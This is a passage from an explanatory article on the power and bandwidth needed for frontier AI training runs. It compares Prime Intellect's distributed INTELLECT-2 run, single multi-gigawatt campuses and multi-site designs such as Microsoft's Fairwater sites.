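The chips that generate attempts don't need the newest version of the model either. Developers often let them use a version two to five updates old, so the chips can keep generating while the next one arrives. Sending a model with 2 trillion parameters in 8-bit numbers over a link of 1 terabit per second would take 16 seconds. Such a link has 1/6,000 of the bandwidth in the 23-site design.

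Prime Intellect tested this with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines connected over the internet generated attempts, using four times as much computing as the machines that did the training. The ratio was this high partly because Prime Intellect discarded any set in which all the attempts were equally good or bad, since the model could learn nothing from it. If power divided in the same ratio, a 3 GW run would need only 0.6 GW on a tightly connected campus, and inference sites in several regions could use the other 2.4 GW.

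New Carlisle and Colossus 2 each have more than 0.6 GW already, so a developer might reach 3 GW by linking campuses of that size, without building a larger one. But INTELLECT-2 was tiny compared with a frontier model, and Prime Intellect, which specializes in distributed training, found it more convenient to train the larger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster.

### One campus or several

Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they spread a run over distant sites. A single campus has fewer links that can fail, and scheduling work and saving checkpoints are easier there. The developer deals with one set of local authorities instead of many and doesn't need permits for fiber across several states. A campus also suits any future training method that needs more communication, which a network of distant sites might not be able to run.

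The main advantage of using several sites is access to power, since 1 GW is much easier to find in one place than 4 GW. Utilities may also prefer smaller contracts, because if an AI company went bankrupt, they could find new customers for a few hundred megawatts more easily than for several gigawatts. And a developer that has filled one campus can add another without waiting for new power lines at the first. Epoch AI therefore expects runs above 10 GW to use several sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

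A 3 or 4 GW run falls between these cases. Microsoft linked its Fairwater sites before any AI campus had reached 1 GW, which suggests that developers may combine large campuses earlier than Epoch AI expected. They wouldn't need anything as complicated as 23 sites. Epoch AI's estimate of the Atlanta site's speed implies that it has about 0.5 GW of GB200 racks. Atlanta and the Wisconsin site, which may have 2.7 GW by 2028, could together provide barely enough power for a 3 GW run if Microsoft and OpenAI gave nearly all of both sites to one model.
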